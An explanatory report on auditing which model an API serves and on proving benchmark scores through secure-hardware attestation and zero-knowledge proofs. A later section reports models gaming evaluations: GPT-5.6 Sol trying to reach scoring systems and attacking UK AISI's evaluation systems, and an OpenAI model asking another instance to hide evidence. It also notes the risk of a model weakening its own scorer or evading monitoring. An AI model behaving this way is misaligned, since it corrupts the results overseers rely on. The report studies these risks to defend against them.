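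Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. The test, set to a false positive rate of 1%, flagged 11 of the 31, far more than chance would produce, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The test's code is public, so others can repeat it.

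A service may be flagged even if it hasn't substituted another model. For example, Perplexity's answers varied less than the original Llama 3's, possibly because of different sampling settings. The distance between two services also predicted the difference in their coding scores only moderately well. An evaluator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the host about its configuration or to run the model elsewhere.

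Cai and colleagues got worse results with the same test on 8-bit versions of Llama models. For smaller models, its sensitivity stayed below 20%. For larger ones, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' simulations, in which the test was good at detecting 8-bit quantisation. Cai and colleagues set their threshold by shuffling, which can reduce sensitivity, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Before relying on a negative result, an evaluator should measure the test's sensitivity on the model in question.

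Other ways of identifying a model from its text also detected quantisation poorly. Trained classifiers distinguished quantised models from the originals about half the time, no better than guessing. Models asked to identify themselves gave at most their family and developer, and a hidden instruction could make them claim to be something else. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to each token is more sensitive, but in March 2025, four of the 11 providers Cai and colleagues listed didn't supply them.

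An audit can also flag legitimate changes in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its audit flagged different kinds of changes.

| Change to the service | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| A different base model | 78% |
| A small change in temperature | 8% |
| A large change in temperature | 30% |
| Temperature set to zero | 60% |
| A different reasoning effort | 61% |

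The paper treats a change in reasoning effort as an honest adjustment, but for someone reproducing a benchmark score, it could matter as much as a change of model. Even with the 8% false-positive rate, most flagged services could be honest if substitution is rare. Suppose five of 100 services substitute the model and the other 95 have only changed the temperature slightly. The audit would flag about four of the five that substitute and about eight of the honest ones.

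A host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to write each answer. It also allows for undocumented differences in settings, which would look like substitution if the service were compared with a single reference setup.

A small amount of substitution is hard to detect, but it has little effect on an average score. If a cheaper model answers 5% of the questions and scores 20 points lower on them, the average falls by only one point. Substitution matters more in a safety test, where a single harmful answer can be the main finding.

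A host could also recognise benchmark questions and use the real model only for those. The benchmark score would then be correct for the named model but wrong for the service customers use. Sending new prompts that resemble ordinary use makes the test harder to recognise.

All of these tests need a trusted copy to compare against, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. But outsiders can still compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. For example, an evaluator who tested a model before release could save its answers to a set of prompts and check whether the released version behaves the same way.

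### Running the test inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can prove which model took a test without revealing the model's weights to the evaluator. It creates an isolated area, called an enclave, whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software the enclave is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these features to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

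1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts the model for that enclave, and the auditor encrypts the code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, computes a hash of each part and runs the test in a sandbox.
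5. It outputs one overall score. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the hashes, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. Customers can later use the model through another enclave, which refuses to load a model with a different hash.

The attestation proves that a particular model got a particular score with particular code and questions, but it doesn't prove that the score measures what it is supposed to. The enclave will still sign the score if the developer contaminated it by training the model on the questions, or if the model cheated by exploiting a loophole in the scorer.

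The design can also make cheating harder to find, because the enclave releases only the overall score and reviewers have no transcripts to read. The parties could agree to run a transcript reviewer inside the enclave and publish the number of flags it raises, but they would have to trust that reviewer without reading the transcripts.

Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on more than one company's hardware. This makes a forged score less likely but a leak more likely, since an attacker who breaks any one enclave can steal the model and the questions.

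The largest model Schnabl and colleagues tested was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits to fit in memory. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for a higher-precision version run on an ordinary GPU with a different context size. The attested score was therefore for a noticeably weaker model than the original. Processing 100,000 tokens in the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as on the GPU, and would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Their reported figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU and leaves out the cost of the enclave.

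Most of that overhead came from the lack of a GPU, and newer GPUs have similar protections built in. Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100 with and without these protections. The protections reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on one H100 and also found the secure mode practical, though noticeably slower to respond. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's later Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs too. This removes one obstacle to testing models too large for a single GPU. These measurements cover the performance overhead of running a model securely, but a complete audit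 would also have to protect the test's tools and scorer.

### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. South and colleagues use this to prove a model's benchmark score while keeping its weights private:

1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic conditions that the model's calculations must satisfy. From this, the developer creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
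2. The developer runs the benchmark normally and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, the developer creates a proof that the private weights would produce it from that input. Each proof includes a hash of the weights.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, or combines them into one proof of the overall score that keeps the individual answers private.
5. A reader uses the checking key to verify the proofs and confirms that the hash is the same throughout.

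A customer can later ask the developer to prove that the same weights produced a particular answer. The developer can supply the proof after giving the answer, so ordinary use doesn't have to slow down.

Early versions were slow. For nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters, a proof took 2,781 seconds to create and about three seconds to check. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates. At that speed, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions, with one token per answer, would take 16 days on one machine, and proving 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take almost nine years.

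Proofs have become much faster since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, takes 388 seconds to prove one inference by a Llama model with seven billion parameters. The paper's method takes a fraction of a second, but it checks only selected paths through the model and reveals the weights along them.

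*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a complete answer from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about six cents. Proving 500 such sequences would take about 13 hours and cost roughly $32, which many evaluators could afford.

However, Sable doesn't fully hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the current system is suitable only for open-weight models. Sable also proves the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. The modified Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Modified versions of two other Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. That is close enough for many comparisons, but the evaluator should attribute the proven score to the modified version.

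The largest model in this research is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic that handles this model at about 111 tokens per second. By default, each proof covers 1,024 tokens of text but confirms only the one token that follows. An optional mode checks every token of an answer by a looser standard. FlashProve also can't show whether the host cut an answer short, which could matter for a benchmark that grades complete solutions.

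Another way to reduce the computation needed is to prove only part of each calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 chunks. The host must commit to the values passed between chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. This took 1,259 seconds, but a single false chunk in the middle has only a 1.9% chance of being detected.

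An auditor is more likely to catch a host that cheats throughout a benchmark. If the host fakes one chunk for each of 500 questions, an auditor who draws a new sample for each question is almost certain to catch it. The chance drops to about 17% if the host fakes only ten answers, which could still add two points to the score. Proving the samples for all 500 questions would take about a week.

| System | Largest language model tested | Measured cost | Keeps weights private? |
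|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues (secure hardware) | 8 billion parameters, 4-bit | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Yes |
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | No |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for five of 163 chunks | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token window | Yes |

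A mathematical proof doesn't require trust in a hardware company, but like an attestation, it can't show what the test measures. South and colleagues write that an attested result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could also prove the scores of 20 versions of a model and publish only the best score. If an agent reads a web page during a test, a proof of the model's calculations treats the page as an input and can't show whether the page contained the answer.

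### When the tested model works on its own tests

Both methods assume that the evaluator's code was sound when the test began. Developers increasingly use AI models to write and repair that code, sometimes including the model being tested. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations.

A model in this position could deliberately weaken a test, but an accidental error seems more likely. Suppose a scorer rejects ten of 500 answers because of a formatting problem. A model asked to fix it might make the scorer so lenient that it also accepts ten wrong answers, which would add two percentage points to the score. An attestation would correctly record the hash of the altered scorer, but someone would still have to read the code to find the error.

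The evaluator can check a repair to the scorer by running the old and new versions on saved answers and reading every answer whose grade changed. A person or an unrelated model should review the new code, and the control tasks should still give the expected results. These precautions take little effort compared with repeating a major evaluation.

In 2026, some models also tried to reach scoring systems without being asked, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. In UK AISI's impossible hacking task, the model attacked the institute's evaluation systems but did no damage and leaked nothing. UK AISI says the attack could have succeeded against less secure systems, and it has since strengthened its own.

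Keeping the scorer outside the model's environment prevents many of these attacks. CAISI also advises evaluators to stop models from editing the files used in scoring and to delete files that reveal solutions.

A model at OpenAI tried to get another instance to hide evidence, so evaluators also need to be careful about using one copy of a model to review another's transcripts. Using models from several developers as reviewers would make the result depend less on one model's honesty.

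### How independent the evaluator is

Technical checks can't force anyone to publish an unwelcome result. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check it only for confidential information. METR considers this kind of review reasonable, and it was free to publish anything based only on public information.

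METR's openness about these terms makes its report more credible. But an informal understanding is weakest when the findings are bad for the company, because the company then has the most reason to use its legal rights. A contract could limit the company to removing specific secrets, and require the report to show where the company removed something and whether the removal affected a conclusion.

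An evaluator's independence also depends on access. OpenAI gave METR the final model, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without some of its safeguards. But METR says an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring. That would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Evaluators who work inside a company could get such access, but they would depend more on its cooperation, so a guaranteed right to publish would be more important.

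Lack of time can limit an evaluator as much as a contract can. UK AISI warns that faster release schedules may pressure outside evaluators to work too quickly to verify their results. Three days of full access may produce a less thorough evaluation than a month of more limited access. A report should therefore state how long the evaluator had and which planned checks it skipped.

CAISI's guidance on cheating covers how to run a test and report its results, but not who should pay the evaluator, who should choose the tests or who may block publication. Readers have to look for these terms in each report, along with any financial links between the evaluator and the developer.
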